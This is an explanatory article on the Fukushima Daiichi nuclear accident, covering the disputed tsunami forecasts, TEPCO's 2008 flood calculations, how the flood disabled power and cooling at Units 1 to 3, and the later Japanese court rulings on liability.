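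The method was less restrictive about earthquakes than TEPCO's use of it suggests, because engineers were supposed to consider any earthquake near the plate boundary whose future occurrence they could not rule out. But they could also place the source according to where earthquakes had happened before, which left out the trench off Fukushima. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say best practice is to assume that the largest known event can happen anywhere along the coast in question, which by their estimate would have meant a design earthquake of at least magnitude 8.2. They wrote after the accident, but they base the point on Ando's widely cited 1970s study of the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan. Other specialists thought well of the Japanese approach, and a 2009 report for the American regulator ranked it among the most advanced in the world.

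### A tsunami earthquake anywhere along the trench

In July 2002, five months after the JSCE method appeared, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published its own assessment of the trench. Japan had created the Headquarters after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, and it produces long-term forecasts of large earthquakes. Its scientists counted three tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years (1611, 1677 and 1896). They could not show that such earthquakes recurred in the same places, and the plate boundary had the same basic structure from north to south. They therefore concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896, on a fault about 200 kilometres long, could happen anywhere in an 800-kilometre strip from northern Sanriku to Boso.

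Three earthquakes in 400 years is one every 133 years, which gives a 20 percent chance of another somewhere in the strip within thirty years. A 200-kilometre stretch is a quarter of the strip, so it would have one about every 530 years, and the chance of one there within thirty years would be 6 percent.

The first doubts came from members of the committee that wrote the forecast. According to minutes quoted in the ruling posted by MEXT, members said they knew almost nothing about the source of the 1611 earthquake, and some thought it might have been off the Kuril Islands, far to the north. The 1677 earthquake might have been closer to land or on a different plate boundary. One speaker worried that dropping too many events would lower the probability and weaken the warning. In June 2002 a member of the group reviewing the draft asked whether the committee had forced earthquakes of unknown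 origin into the category.

That August the president of the Seismological Society of Japan wrote to the headquarters, complaining that the forecast was far less certain than those for other areas and urging it to treat what was unknown as unknown. The headquarters corrected the passage on 1611. In March 2003 it graded its confidence in the forecast on a scale from A to D, giving an A for the earthquake's size but a C, "somewhat low", for both its location and its probability.

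The count is uncertain, but even if only the 1896 earthquake belongs in the category, the rate falls to one in 400 years for the strip and one in 1,600 years for a 200-kilometre stretch. The lower figure is still more than six times the rate of once in 10,000 years. The estimate for the stretch off Fukushima depends crucially on the assumption that it is as likely to break as the others.

Geologists had reasons to doubt that. Seabed surveys published in 2001 and 2002 found a thick wedge of soft sediment near the northern part of the trench but none in the south, off Fukushima. A 2003 paper suggested that even a large, slow earthquake off Fukushima might not move the sea floor up or down enough to cause a large tsunami. Many seismologists also believed that the old, cold plate sliding under north-eastern Japan was too weakly attached off Fukushima to produce giant earthquakes.

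There was also evidence that a tsunami earthquake could occur off Fukushima. A 1980 study of 611 earthquakes had found a belt of slow-shaking ones along the inner slope of the trench, and tsunami earthquakes are large earthquakes of this kind. In 2006 Hiroo Kanamori, who had first identified tsunami earthquakes as a type, warned with two colleagues that one could occur off Fukushima or Ibaraki. The scientist who had led the headquarters' forecasting group later testified that it was hard to believe the plate would produce such earthquakes in the north and south but never in between. He thought the lack of one off Fukushima in 400 years was due to chance. This is plausible, because if the mean interval is 530 years, a given stretch of the trench has a 47 percent chance of going 400 years without one.

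Much of the expert opinion in the ruling comes from statements that scientists wrote for lawsuits after the accident, when hindsight and the parties' interests could have influenced them. The JSCE's surveys, which supplied the weights for its logic tree, are better evidence of what specialists thought before the accident. In the 2004 survey, which counted each seismologist's answer four times, the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench received a weight of 0.50 overall and 0.65 from the seismologists. In 2008, the weights were 0.40 for the view that these earthquakes could happen only where they had occurred before, 0.35 for anywhere but with less slip in the south, and 0.25 for anywhere with equal slip. The specialists were divided, but the possibility that TEPCO's design height left out received at least half of the weight both times.

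TEPCO and the JSCE used the forecast only in the probabilistic study, not in setting the design height. They could cite a precedent from January 2006, when a panel of the Central Disaster Management Council, which the prime minister chairs, chose the earthquakes for which towns in the north-east should prepare. The panel selected only those that had struck repeatedly, reasoning that the others were unlikely in the near future, and left out the stretch off Fukushima. According to the plaintiffs in the case posted by MEXT, many of the earthquake and tsunami scholars involved had urged the panel to adopt the headquarters' view.

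The council's choice was a weak guide for a nuclear plant. Deciding which earthquakes towns should prepare for first is a reasonable way to use a limited budget, but nuclear designers have to consider events too rare to appear more than once in written records. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission made this explicit in September 2006, when its revised guidelines required plants to withstand even a tsunami that was extremely rare but reasonable to assume during their operating lives.

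### TEPCO's 2008 calculation

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ordered power companies to check their existing plants against the new guidelines, using the latest knowledge. TEPCO had to decide whether that included the 2002 forecast. In early 2008 it consulted an expert, who advised it to include a tsunami source on the trench off Fukushima because nobody could rule out a large earthquake there. That spring TEPCO's engineers moved the fault model of the 1896 earthquake to that part of the trench and simulated the tsunami.

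| Earthquake | In front of the plant | South side of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 type, moved to the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m | 15.7 m |
| 1677 type, moved to the same area | not given | about 13.6 m |
| 869 (Jogan) | 8.7–9.2 m | not given |
| Actual tsunami of March 2011 | 14–15 m (flood height) | 16–17 m (flood height) |

In the simulation, the 1896-type earthquake produced very different tsunami heights in different places. In front of Unit 2 the water reached 9.3 metres, just below the level of the main site. The highest figure at the intakes, 10.2 metres, was near Unit 5, where the ground is at 13 metres. South of Unit 4, where there was no breakwater, the water ran up onto the site and reached 15.7 metres. It then spread north and stood 2.6 metres deep around the Unit 4 reactor building. Someone who looked only at the intake heights could conclude that the main buildings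 would stay dry.

Staff reported the results to management on 10 June, and management asked for more work. At a second meeting on 31 July, staff said a breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take four years. TEPCO decided not to change the design height yet and to ask the JSCE how to model an earthquake on that part of the trench. It made the formal request in June 2009, and the JSCE aimed to finish by October 2012.

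TEPCO later said it had treated the calculation as hypothetical because the JSCE method had no tsunami source on the trench off Fukushima and nobody had settled on a model for one. The headquarters had published an area, a magnitude and a probability, but not the detailed fault model that a simulation needs. An engineer who had to justify a very expensive wall could reasonably want a model that other specialists accepted.

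Although there was no model, TEPCO's engineers made the calculation by borrowing the one for the 1896 earthquake. In the ruling posted by MEXT, the court rated the foreseeability of such a tsunami as low, but thought it would have been hard to call this use of the forecast unreasonable. Most of the remaining uncertainty was about how far the water would rise above the site. In December 2010 the JSCE subcommittee was leaning towards a milder source for the southern trench, based on the 1677 earthquake, and even this gave about 13.6 metres on the south side. The referral might have spared TEPCO from building an unnecessarily high wall, but the site would have flooded under both models being discussed.

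TEPCO admitted another motive in 2012. AFP's *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) quotes a company reform document that mentions a "latent fear" of having to shut down plants until measures against severe accidents were in place. Managers had also worried that new measures would make local residents doubt the safety of the existing plants. The quoted passages concern severe accidents in general and do not mention the July 2008 meeting, so they are evidence about the company's attitudes more than about that decision.

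To prepare for the JSCE's answer, TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection for Fukushima in August 2010. The group met four times before the accident. It looked at breakwaters, watertight buildings and equipment placed higher up, and found technical problems with each option. It planned for work to begin by October 2012.

### The Jogan tsunami of 869

The other challenge to the tsunami height came from evidence of a great tsunami in the year 869, during the Jogan era. A chronicle records that it drowned about 1,000 people on the Sendai plain, north of the plant. In 1986 a researcher found sand there deposited by a tsunami. In 1990 a study by Tohoku Electric, the neighbouring power company, concluded that the water had been 2.5 to 3 metres high on the plain and had gone about 3 kilometres inland.

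At first this evidence suggested little danger to Fukushima Daiichi. In 2001 researchers found similar sand at Soma, about 50 kilometres north of the plant. Using a model of the earthquake, they estimated that the wave was 6 to 12 metres high along the coast north of Soma but only 2 to 4 metres high to the south, including at the plant.

In 2008, the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues compared the known deposits with simulated floods from several possible faults. The floods from two of the faults matched the deposits well. Satake gave TEPCO a draft of the paper in October, and by December the company's engineers had calculated a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the intakes (the Science Council gives 8.9 as the lower figure). A tsunami that high would have flooded the seawater pumps but not reached the main buildings.

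TEPCO also put off acting on this result, citing the call in Satake's own paper for more surveys to determine the source. The deposits known at the time were not enough to establish how far south the fault had extended. TEPCO asked the JSCE to consider this earthquake too, and surveyed the Fukushima coast for sand between December 2009 and March 2010. It found Jogan deposits about 10 kilometres north of the plant, and at heights of up to about 4 metres in the north of the prefecture, but none to the south.

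TEPCO told a scientific conference about the missing sand, but this was weak evidence about past tsunamis at the plant itself. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist's remark that nobody should expect records of a flood where a high cliff used to stand, and TEPCO had removed the cliff at the site in the 1960s. In 2010 other researchers estimated that tsunamis like the Jogan one had returned every 450 to 800 years, so another might already be due.

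NISA, the regulator, had known about the issue since at least June 2009, when Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, asked at a meeting of its review panel why TEPCO's interim safety report did not mention the Jogan tsunami. He called the omission "unacceptable" (Kageyama 2012, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*). NISA replied that the interim report covered only shaking and that the final report would cover tsunamis. It approved the interim report in July. In September TEPCO gave its Jogan heights to NISA officials, who saw no urgency and did not report the matter to their superiors.

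Everyone in this dispute underestimated the earthquake. The headquarters had expected a magnitude of about 8.2 along the trench, and neither it nor TEPCO had expected several source regions to rupture together, as they did in 2011. According to the Science Council's summary, later studies describe the 2011 tsunami as a Jogan-type wave and an 1896-type wave on top of each other. TEPCO had calculated the two separately in 2008.

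### The briefing of 7 March 2011

By early 2011 the headquarters was revising its forecast. On 3 March TEPCO asked the education ministry, which houses the headquarters, to adjust the wording of the new version. The ministry said it would consider clarifying passages that might mislead readers.

Four days before the tsunami, TEPCO staff brought a three-page paper marked "handle with care" to a meeting at NISA. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed the agency's earthquake safety section, had called the meeting after hearing about the Jogan research. He told Kageyama that the meeting was polite and lasted thirty or forty minutes, and that he was seeing the estimates for the first time. The paper compared TEPCO's official tsunami height with two newer projections. Kageyama reports that these went up to 10 metres, but the Science Council says TEPCO presented the 15.7-metre result. Both accounts may refer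 to the 1896-type calculation, which gave 10.2 metres at the intakes and 15.7 metres on the south side.

Kobayashi said he told TEPCO that it needed to respond quickly if the numbers were right. A company spokeswoman later said that the government had ordered no immediate action and that none of the findings were conclusive. Under the paper's timetable, TEPCO would review tsunami preparations at all its plants by mid-April and deliver a new assessment of Fukushima Daiichi by October.

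## How did the flood lead to three meltdowns?

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had already shut down when the tsunami arrived, but their fuel was still producing heat, and the water destroyed the electrical equipment and pumps needed to remove it. Units 1, 2 and 3 each had a backup system that could cool the reactor for a while without that equipment. Unit 1's stopped almost at once, Unit 3's on the second night and Unit 2's on the fourth day. The first technical volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) gives the most detailed timeline, drawing on investigations by Japan's government, its parliament and TEPCO.

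### From the earthquake to the tsunami

When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut for refuelling and inspection. Sensors detected the shaking, and within about a minute control rods had stopped the nuclear reaction in the running units. The earthquake cut off outside power by damaging the switchyard and power lines, but the designers had planned for such a loss. By 14:48 the emergency diesel generators were supplying alternating current (AC), which drives most of the pumps and charges the batteries. The batteries supply direct current (DC) to instruments, controls and some valves.

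Shutdown stops fission, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat. A common approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives this decay heat as a share of the power before shutdown:

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

Here *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For reactors with the thermal power of those at Fukushima Daiichi, after a year of running, it gives roughly:

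| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 88 MW | 152 MW |
| 50 minutes | 1.1% | 15 MW | 27 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 6.5 MW | 11 MW |
| 3 days | 0.3% | 4.6 MW | 8 MW |

The heat falls quickly at first, but after fifty minutes it takes about twelve more hours to halve. Fifteen megawatts can boil away about 20 tonnes of cold water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level drops below the top of the fuel and the exposed fuel overheats.

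### How one flood disabled almost every generator

The first tsunami wave, 4 to 5 metres high, reached the site at about 15:27 and did no serious damage. TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* timed the second wave by combining a series of photographs with readings from a wave gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore. A little water reached the 10-metre ground around Units 1 to 4 at about 15:35:30, and large-scale flooding began about 45 seconds later. The flood almost covered an electrical room 5 metres high, which puts the water's surface at about O.P. +15 metres.

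The seawater pumps for all six units stood in the open on the 4-metre level, and most of the generators were in basements 7 to 8 metres below the ground around the buildings. The level of that ground was the cliff edge, because once water rose above it and entered the buildings, it could run down to the generators and the switchgear, which connects them to the pumps.

| Unit | Generators | What happened |
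|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two water-cooled, in the basement | Flooded |
| 2 | One water-cooled, in the basement | Flooded |
| 2 | One air-cooled, on the ground floor of a shared fuel-storage building | Generator survived, but its switchgear in the basement flooded |
| 3 | Two water-cooled, in the basement | Flooded |
| 4 | One water-cooled, in the basement | Already out of service for maintenance |
| 4 | One air-cooled, in the same shared building | Generator survived, but its switchgear in the basement flooded |
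| 5 | Two water-cooled, in the basement | Lost their seawater cooling |
| 6 | Two water-cooled, in the basement | Lost their seawater cooling |
| 6 | One air-cooled, on the ground floor of a separate building | Kept running |

The tsunami disabled eleven of the thirteen generators, and a twelfth was also unavailable. The air-cooled generators added diversity because they could run without the seawater pumps. But those at Units 2 and 4 depended on switchgear in a basement, so the flood disabled them along with the water-cooled generators. The Director General's report in the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* concludes that the flood challenged the first three levels of defence in depth at the same time. The equipment meant for the fourth level, controlling a severe accident, was also unavailable.

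The batteries were in basements at Units 1, 2 and 4 and on mezzanine floors at Units 3, 5 and 6. Because of this difference of part of a storey, Units 1, 2 and 4 lost DC power within about fifteen minutes, while operators at the other units could still monitor their reactors. In the control room for Units 1 and 2, the gauges for reactor pressure and water level went dead, as did the lamps showing whether valves were open. This left operators unable to follow many of the emergency procedures, which depended on particular readings.

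### What the procedures had assumed about power

Engineers call the loss of all AC power a station blackout. TEPCO's blackout procedures assumed that operators would have to cope for eight hours, about as long as the batteries were designed to last. TEPCO expected them to have restored power by then from one of several outside lines or borrowed it from a neighbouring unit. Power-sharing cables connected unit 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6.

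The plan assumed that operators could rely on a working neighbouring unit, but the flood had cut power to both units in each of the first two pairs, Units 1 and 2 and Units 3 and 4. The flood was beyond the design basis, and the plan had also overlooked that one event could disable neighbouring units together. The blackout lasted nine days at Units 1 and 2 and more than fourteen days at Units 3 and 4.

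No procedure covered the loss of both AC and DC power. The instructions for venting the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, were written for operators who could open the valves from the control room. They did not cover opening the valves by hand without electricity or compressed air. According to the IAEA Director General's report, TEPCO's severe-accident guidelines also did not cover a loss of power at several units at once, so operators had not trained for it.

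More generators alone would not have solved the problem, because the flood had ruined most of the switchboards that crews could have connected them to. The first truck carrying a generator arrived at about 22:00 on 11 March, and 23 power-supply vehicles were on the site by the next morning, but crews did not get power to Unit 1 until about 15:30 on 12 March.

### Unit 1: cooling lost within the hour

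| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last built-in cooling stopped | 11 March, about 15:37 | 14 March, about 13:00 | 13 March, 02:42 |
| Fire engines began pumping water in | 12 March, about 04:00 | 14 March, 19:54 | 13 March, 09:25 |
| Time between the two | about 12 hours | about 7 hours | about 7 hours |
| Hydrogen explosion in the reactor building | 12 March, 15:36 | None | 14 March, 11:01 |

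Unit 1, the oldest reactor, had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pump. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in tanks of cooler water, condenses, and runs back into the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours, but the system works only if its valves are open.

Both loops of the condenser started automatically after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor so fast that operators stopped them at 15:03 to stay within a limit of 55 °C an hour. The operators then controlled the pressure by switching one loop on and off. They had just switched it off when the tsunami arrived, and then the power failed.

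The design of the valves made things worse. The valves are supposed to close if a condenser pipe breaks, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. A loss of DC power to the control circuit triggers the same response. Valves whose motors still have power then close, and the rest stay where they are. Some valves inside the containment had AC motors, so their final position depended on whether AC or DC power failed first in those few minutes.

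At 18:18 some of the indicator lamps came back on and showed that valves outside the containment were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They closed one of the valves again at 18:25 without telling the site's emergency centre. After midnight, a TEPCO managing director still believed that the condenser was working.

The staff were wrong about Unit 2 as well. At 21:01, the emergency centre told the government that the water there would fall below the top of the fuel by about 21:40. In fact Unit 2's cooling system was running, but nobody could confirm this until the early hours of 12 March.

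When workers connected temporary batteries to Unit 1's water gauge, it showed water 20 centimetres above the fuel. This was probably false, because the gauge measures the level against a reference column of water and reads too high if that column boils away. A better sign of the fuel's state came half an hour later, when workers reported that one of them had received 0.8 millisieverts of radiation in about ten seconds at the entrance to the reactor building.

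Exposed fuel is dangerous partly because its metal casing is a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at high temperatures and releases hydrogen and more heat. The containment was full of nitrogen, so hydrogen could not burn there, but the building around it contained air. The accident procedures relied on the nitrogen and on venting to deal with hydrogen, and did not explicitly cover removing it in a severe accident.

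By 23:50 the containment pressure had reached 0.6 megapascals, above the design maximum of 0.528. Shortly after midnight the site superintendent ordered preparations for venting, which took more than fourteen hours. Part of the delay came from waiting for confirmation that the nearby town of Okuma had been evacuated. High radiation then drove back a team that had gone to open a valve by hand, and workers eventually opened a larger one with a portable compressor.

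Meanwhile, fire engines had started pumping fresh water into the reactor, but many hours too late and too slowly. They delivered about 80 tonnes between 04:00 and 14:53 on 12 March, or a little over 7 tonnes an hour. By the decay heat formula, the fuel could boil away about 10 tonnes an hour at that stage, and some of the pumped water went down side pipes instead of reaching the reactor.

By 15:30 crews had laid a hose for seawater and connected a power-supply truck. At 15:36 hydrogen exploded in the upper part of the reactor building and wrecked both. Seawater began to flow at 19:04.

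### Unit 3: a pump the operators switched off

Units 2 and 3 had a different system, in which steam from the reactor drove a small turbine that ran a pump to push water back in. The pump needed no AC power, but operators needed DC power to control it. At Unit 3 the batteries had survived, and the operators made them last by disconnecting lights and non-essential instruments. The pump ran for more than twenty hours, until 11:36 on 12 March. About an hour later, a larger emergency pump, also driven by steam, started automatically.

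The larger pump used so much steam that the pressure in the reactor fell too low to drive it properly. By the early hours of 13 March the operators feared that the pump's turbine would break and release radioactive steam outside the containment. They planned to switch to a diesel fire pump, which could work only at low pressure, and to keep the reactor's pressure low by opening relief valves.

The operators stopped the steam-driven pump at 02:42, but the relief valves did not open. The pressure soon rose too high for the fire pump, and they could not restart the steam-driven one. Their fear for the turbine was reasonable, but they had shut down a working pump before checking that they could use its replacement. Workers collected car batteries to operate the relief valves, and the pressure dropped at about 09:08. Fire engines began pumping in water seventeen minutes later.

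By then the fuel had gone without cooling for almost seven hours. Hydrogen collected in the building and exploded on the morning of 14 March. Some had also flowed through shared exhaust pipes into the building at Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel, and that building exploded at about 06:14 the next day. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, estimated in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) that the damage at Unit 4 would have required at least 400 kilograms of hydrogen.

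### Unit 2: almost three days without control

The operators restarted Unit 2's steam-driven pump at 15:39 on 11 March, just before the unit lost its DC power. The pump then ran for nearly three days with nobody able to control it, although its designers had only required it to last four hours.

This gave the site superintendent time to prepare. On 13 March workers laid hoses for seawater and opened the containment vent valves, although the pressure was still too low for venting to start. The explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March undid much of this work. It damaged hoses and fire engines, and afterwards workers found one of Unit 2's vent valves closed and could not reopen it.

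About two hours after the explosion, a falling water level and rising pressure in the reactor indicated that the pump had failed. The fire engines could not pump against the high pressure, but releasing steam from the reactor would raise the pressure in a containment that the staff could not vent. They tried to restore the vent, then gave up and began trying to open relief valves at 16:34. By 19:03 the reactor pressure was low enough to pump in water, but the fire engine had run out of fuel. Water began to flow at 19:54.

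Neither venting route worked. At 06:14 on 15 March, workers heard an explosion that TEPCO later traced to Unit 4. Between 07:20 and 11:25, the pressure in Unit 2's main containment chamber fell from 0.73 to 0.155 megapascals. At 09:00, the dose rate at the main gate reached nearly 12 millisieverts an hour, the highest since the accident began. Unit 2's containment had failed, and radioactive material was escaping without passing through the water that would have trapped much of it.

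### The people around the plant

The authorities widened the evacuation zone as conditions at the reactors worsened. On the evening of 11 March the prefecture ordered people within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave, and half an hour later the national government extended the zone to 3 kilometres. The next day it widened the zone to 10 kilometres and then, after the explosion at Unit 1, to 20. About 78,000 people lived within 20 kilometres. On 15 March the government told everyone between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, and it later advised them to leave voluntarily.

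The explosions injured workers, and the government raised the dose limit for emergency staff from 100 to 250 millisieverts. On the morning of 15 March about 650 people left for another nuclear plant nearby, while an estimated 50 to 70 stayed.

By 2015 the IAEA had attributed no deaths to the radiation, while the earthquake and tsunami had killed more than 15,000 people across Japan. The radiation count leaves out any harm from the evacuation, and many evacuees were still living away from home at that time.

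### How one generator helped save Units 5 and 6

Units 5 and 6 stood on ground at 13 metres, 3 metres higher than the other units. Unit 6's air-cooled generator was on the ground floor of its own building and did not need the seawater pumps. Its switchgear also survived, so Unit 6 never had a station blackout.

Unit 5's reactor had been shut down since 3 January, but it contained fuel and was full of water at high pressure for a leak test. Staff had disabled the remote opening of the relief valves for the test, so the operators had no easy way to lower the pressure. On 12 March they opened a small vent on top of the reactor and ran a cable from Unit 6's generator. They had a pump running by the evening of 13 March, but the pressure had risen again. Workers then went into the containment to restore a relief valve, and water entered the reactor at 05:30 on 14 March.

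That was almost 62 hours after the blackout began. Unit 1 could not have waited that long. Unit 5's fuel had been cooling for more than two months and gave off far less heat, so the generator was only part of the reason it survived. The operators also had working batteries and instruments, and time to recover from failed attempts. Units 5 and 6 both reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

The generator could do nothing for the rest of the site, because no cables connected Units 5 and 6 to Units 1 to 4.

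### Did the earthquake do critical damage?

One dispute about the accident is whether the earthquake broke something in Unit 1 that would have led to a meltdown even without the flood.

Engineers measure shaking in gal, or centimetres per second squared. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* gives the figures for the three units where the shaking exceeded the design basis, in each case from east to west:

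- Unit 2: 550 gal recorded, 438 in the design basis
- Unit 3: 507 recorded, 441 in the design basis
- Unit 5: 548 recorded, 452 in the design basis

The society argues, from past experience at another Japanese plant, that an excess of up to 25 percent would not disable safety systems. The steam-driven pumps at Units 2 and 3 ran for many hours afterwards, which supports this argument.

The shaking at Unit 1 stayed below the design basis that TEPCO had revised in 2008. However, the recorded north-south acceleration of 460 gal was nearly twice the 245 gal calculated for the original design, although the designers had also used a static load of 470 gal. The Nuclear Regulation Authority accepts that very little checking or strengthening to the revised standard had taken place before the earthquake.

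In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that it could not rule out earthquake damage to important equipment, including a small leak of cooling water in Unit 1. A member who was responsible for that part of the report defended the conclusion in an article for CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, went further and wrote that the earthquake had contributed to the damage at Unit 1. The regulator examined the commission's main arguments in 2014:

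- **A small leak could have drained tens of tonnes of water in ten hours.** The regulator found no sign of a leak before the tsunami. From the containment pressure, it calculated that any leak would have lost at most 2.3 tonnes in ten hours, out of about 205 cubic metres of water.
- **One of Unit 1's two emergency power systems failed a minute or two before the other, perhaps before the water arrived.** New data put the failure between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, which roughly matches the flooding of the building. The switchgear for that system was also in a place that would flood sooner.
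- **Workers saw water pouring out on the fourth floor just after the earthquake.** After inspecting the site, the regulator concluded that it had slopped out of the spent fuel pool on the floor above.
- **No operator heard Unit 1's relief valves open, so a leak may have been lowering the pressure.** More than five hours after the earthquake, the pressure was still about high enough to open the valves. In simulations, a leak large enough to keep them closed made the pressure fall much faster.

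The pressure reading is the strongest evidence against a serious leak, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or on timing the flood to the second. A very small leak remains possible, but the flood would have caused the meltdown even without one.

The regulator could not determine why the operators had stopped the isolation condenser. TEPCO cited the cooling limit, but some operators told the commission that they had stopped it to check for leaks. The regulator asked for the records of their testimony, but the National Diet Library, which holds them, refused. The regulator also could not determine whether the valves inside the containment were open on the condenser loop that the operators tried to restart at 18:18. If those valves were closed, nothing the operators did in the control room that evening could have restored the cooling.

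## Was the tsunami foreseeable, and could the accident have been prevented?

TEPCO's engineers had calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres for part of the Fukushima Daiichi site almost three years before the tsunami struck. Whether the accident was foreseeable and preventable involves three separate questions. Could anyone foresee a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground under Units 1 to 4? Did TEPCO or the regulator have a duty to act while experts still disagreed about it? Would the measures they would have chosen have worked, and been ready by March 2011? Investigators and judges have reached opposite verdicts partly because they were answering different questions.

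### The arguments on each side

After 900 hours of hearings and 1,167 interviews, the parliamentary investigation commission put most of the blame on institutions. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu's summary of its 2012 report, the government had left regulation to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power, and officials had put their organisations' interests ahead of public safety.

Acton and Hibbs argue from practice abroad that the accident could have been prevented. After a storm surge flooded two reactors at the Blayais plant in France in December 1999, European countries strengthened their plants against extreme external events, and Japanese operators knew about this. TEPCO could have moved generators and batteries to higher ground or into watertight bunkers, sealed the connections between them and the safety systems, and added another way to remove heat from the reactors. Acton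 and Hibbs are confident that a plant with these upgrades would have withstood the tsunami. They are more cautious about prediction, saying only that better methods "might" have revealed the danger, because warning signs are easier to spot after a disaster.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu are less forgiving about prediction, since they think any experienced tsunami engineer would have noticed the errors in TEPCO's studies. They also reject the suggestion by the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, that raising the generators, batteries and switchgear might not have been enough. They compare this to a driver who followed too closely arguing in court that his brakes might have failed anyway.

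The argument that the accident could not have been prevented starts with the size of the earthquake. The government's disputed 2002 forecast was for an earthquake with a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2, a measure based on the waves an earthquake produces. The 2011 earthquake had a tsunami magnitude of 9.1, which corresponds to more than 20 times the energy.

This is a good argument that nobody predicted the 2011 tsunami, but it does not settle whether a flood at the plant was foreseeable. The cliff edge was at 10 metres, and TEPCO's calculations for both the 1896-type and the 1677-type earthquake put water above that on the south side. From these results, an engineer could have seen that the site might flood, even without expecting a magnitude 9 earthquake. The greater size of the 2011 event matters mainly for judging which protective measures would have worked.

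### What the courts decided

| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Sendai High Court | Evacuees against the state | State liable |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Same case, on appeal | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders against former executives | Executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal trial of former executives | Acquittals final |
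| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders' case, on appeal | Award overturned |

The evacuees argued that the economy minister should have used his legal powers to make TEPCO protect the plant. The Sendai High Court agreed, holding that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami above the site level, and that he should have acted by the end of 2006. Because the evacuees had described specific measures and the state had not shown that the accident would have happened despite them, the court presumed that the measures would have prevented the accident.

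In the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022), a judgment of 17 June, three of the four justices rejected that presumption. They did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. They called TEPCO's 2008 calculation reasonable and said it included a margin for safety. If the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on it, they found, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall, which would probably not have prevented the accident. They held that the state was not liable because the evacuees could not show that an order would have prevented the accident. Much of the disagreement between the two courts was about who should bear the burden of proof when it was uncertain what an order would have achieved.

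Less than a month later, the executives lost in the Tokyo District Court. Forty-eight TEPCO shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. They claimed that keeping water out of the main buildings and critical equipment rooms would have avoided the meltdowns (Fortune, 2022). *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company* (Johnston, 2022) identifies the credibility of the 2002 forecast as the main point of contention. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reports that the court found the executives had known of the risk and could have prevented the disaster by taking the scientific data more seriously.

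On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. According to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, about 1.6 trillion yen of this was for decommissioning, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and related work, and the rest for compensation to victims.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the central reason was that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. According to CNIC, the court also reasoned that halting operations would have impeded the electricity supply and eventually raised prices. In a report carried by MarketBeat, Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that by this logic nobody could ever be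 liable, because predicting earthquakes and tsunamis is still impossible. The shareholders told AFP, in a story on TerraDaily, that they would appeal to the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether that court has ruled.

A citizens' panel forced the only criminal trial over the accident after public prosecutors decided not to bring charges. The case concerned the deaths of, among others, 44 elderly patients from a hospital and a nursing home who died during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023 (The Standard, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*). On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made two of the acquittals final. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. Newsday reports that the court found the 2002 forecast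 was not reliable enough for TEPCO's officials to predict such a tsunami from it.

In its 2022 judgment, a bench of the Supreme Court called TEPCO's calculation reasonable. In its 2025 decision, the same bench found the forecast behind that calculation too unreliable to support a conviction. These findings are compatible because a calculation can be a sensible upper estimate without being certain enough to make waiting for more evidence a crime.

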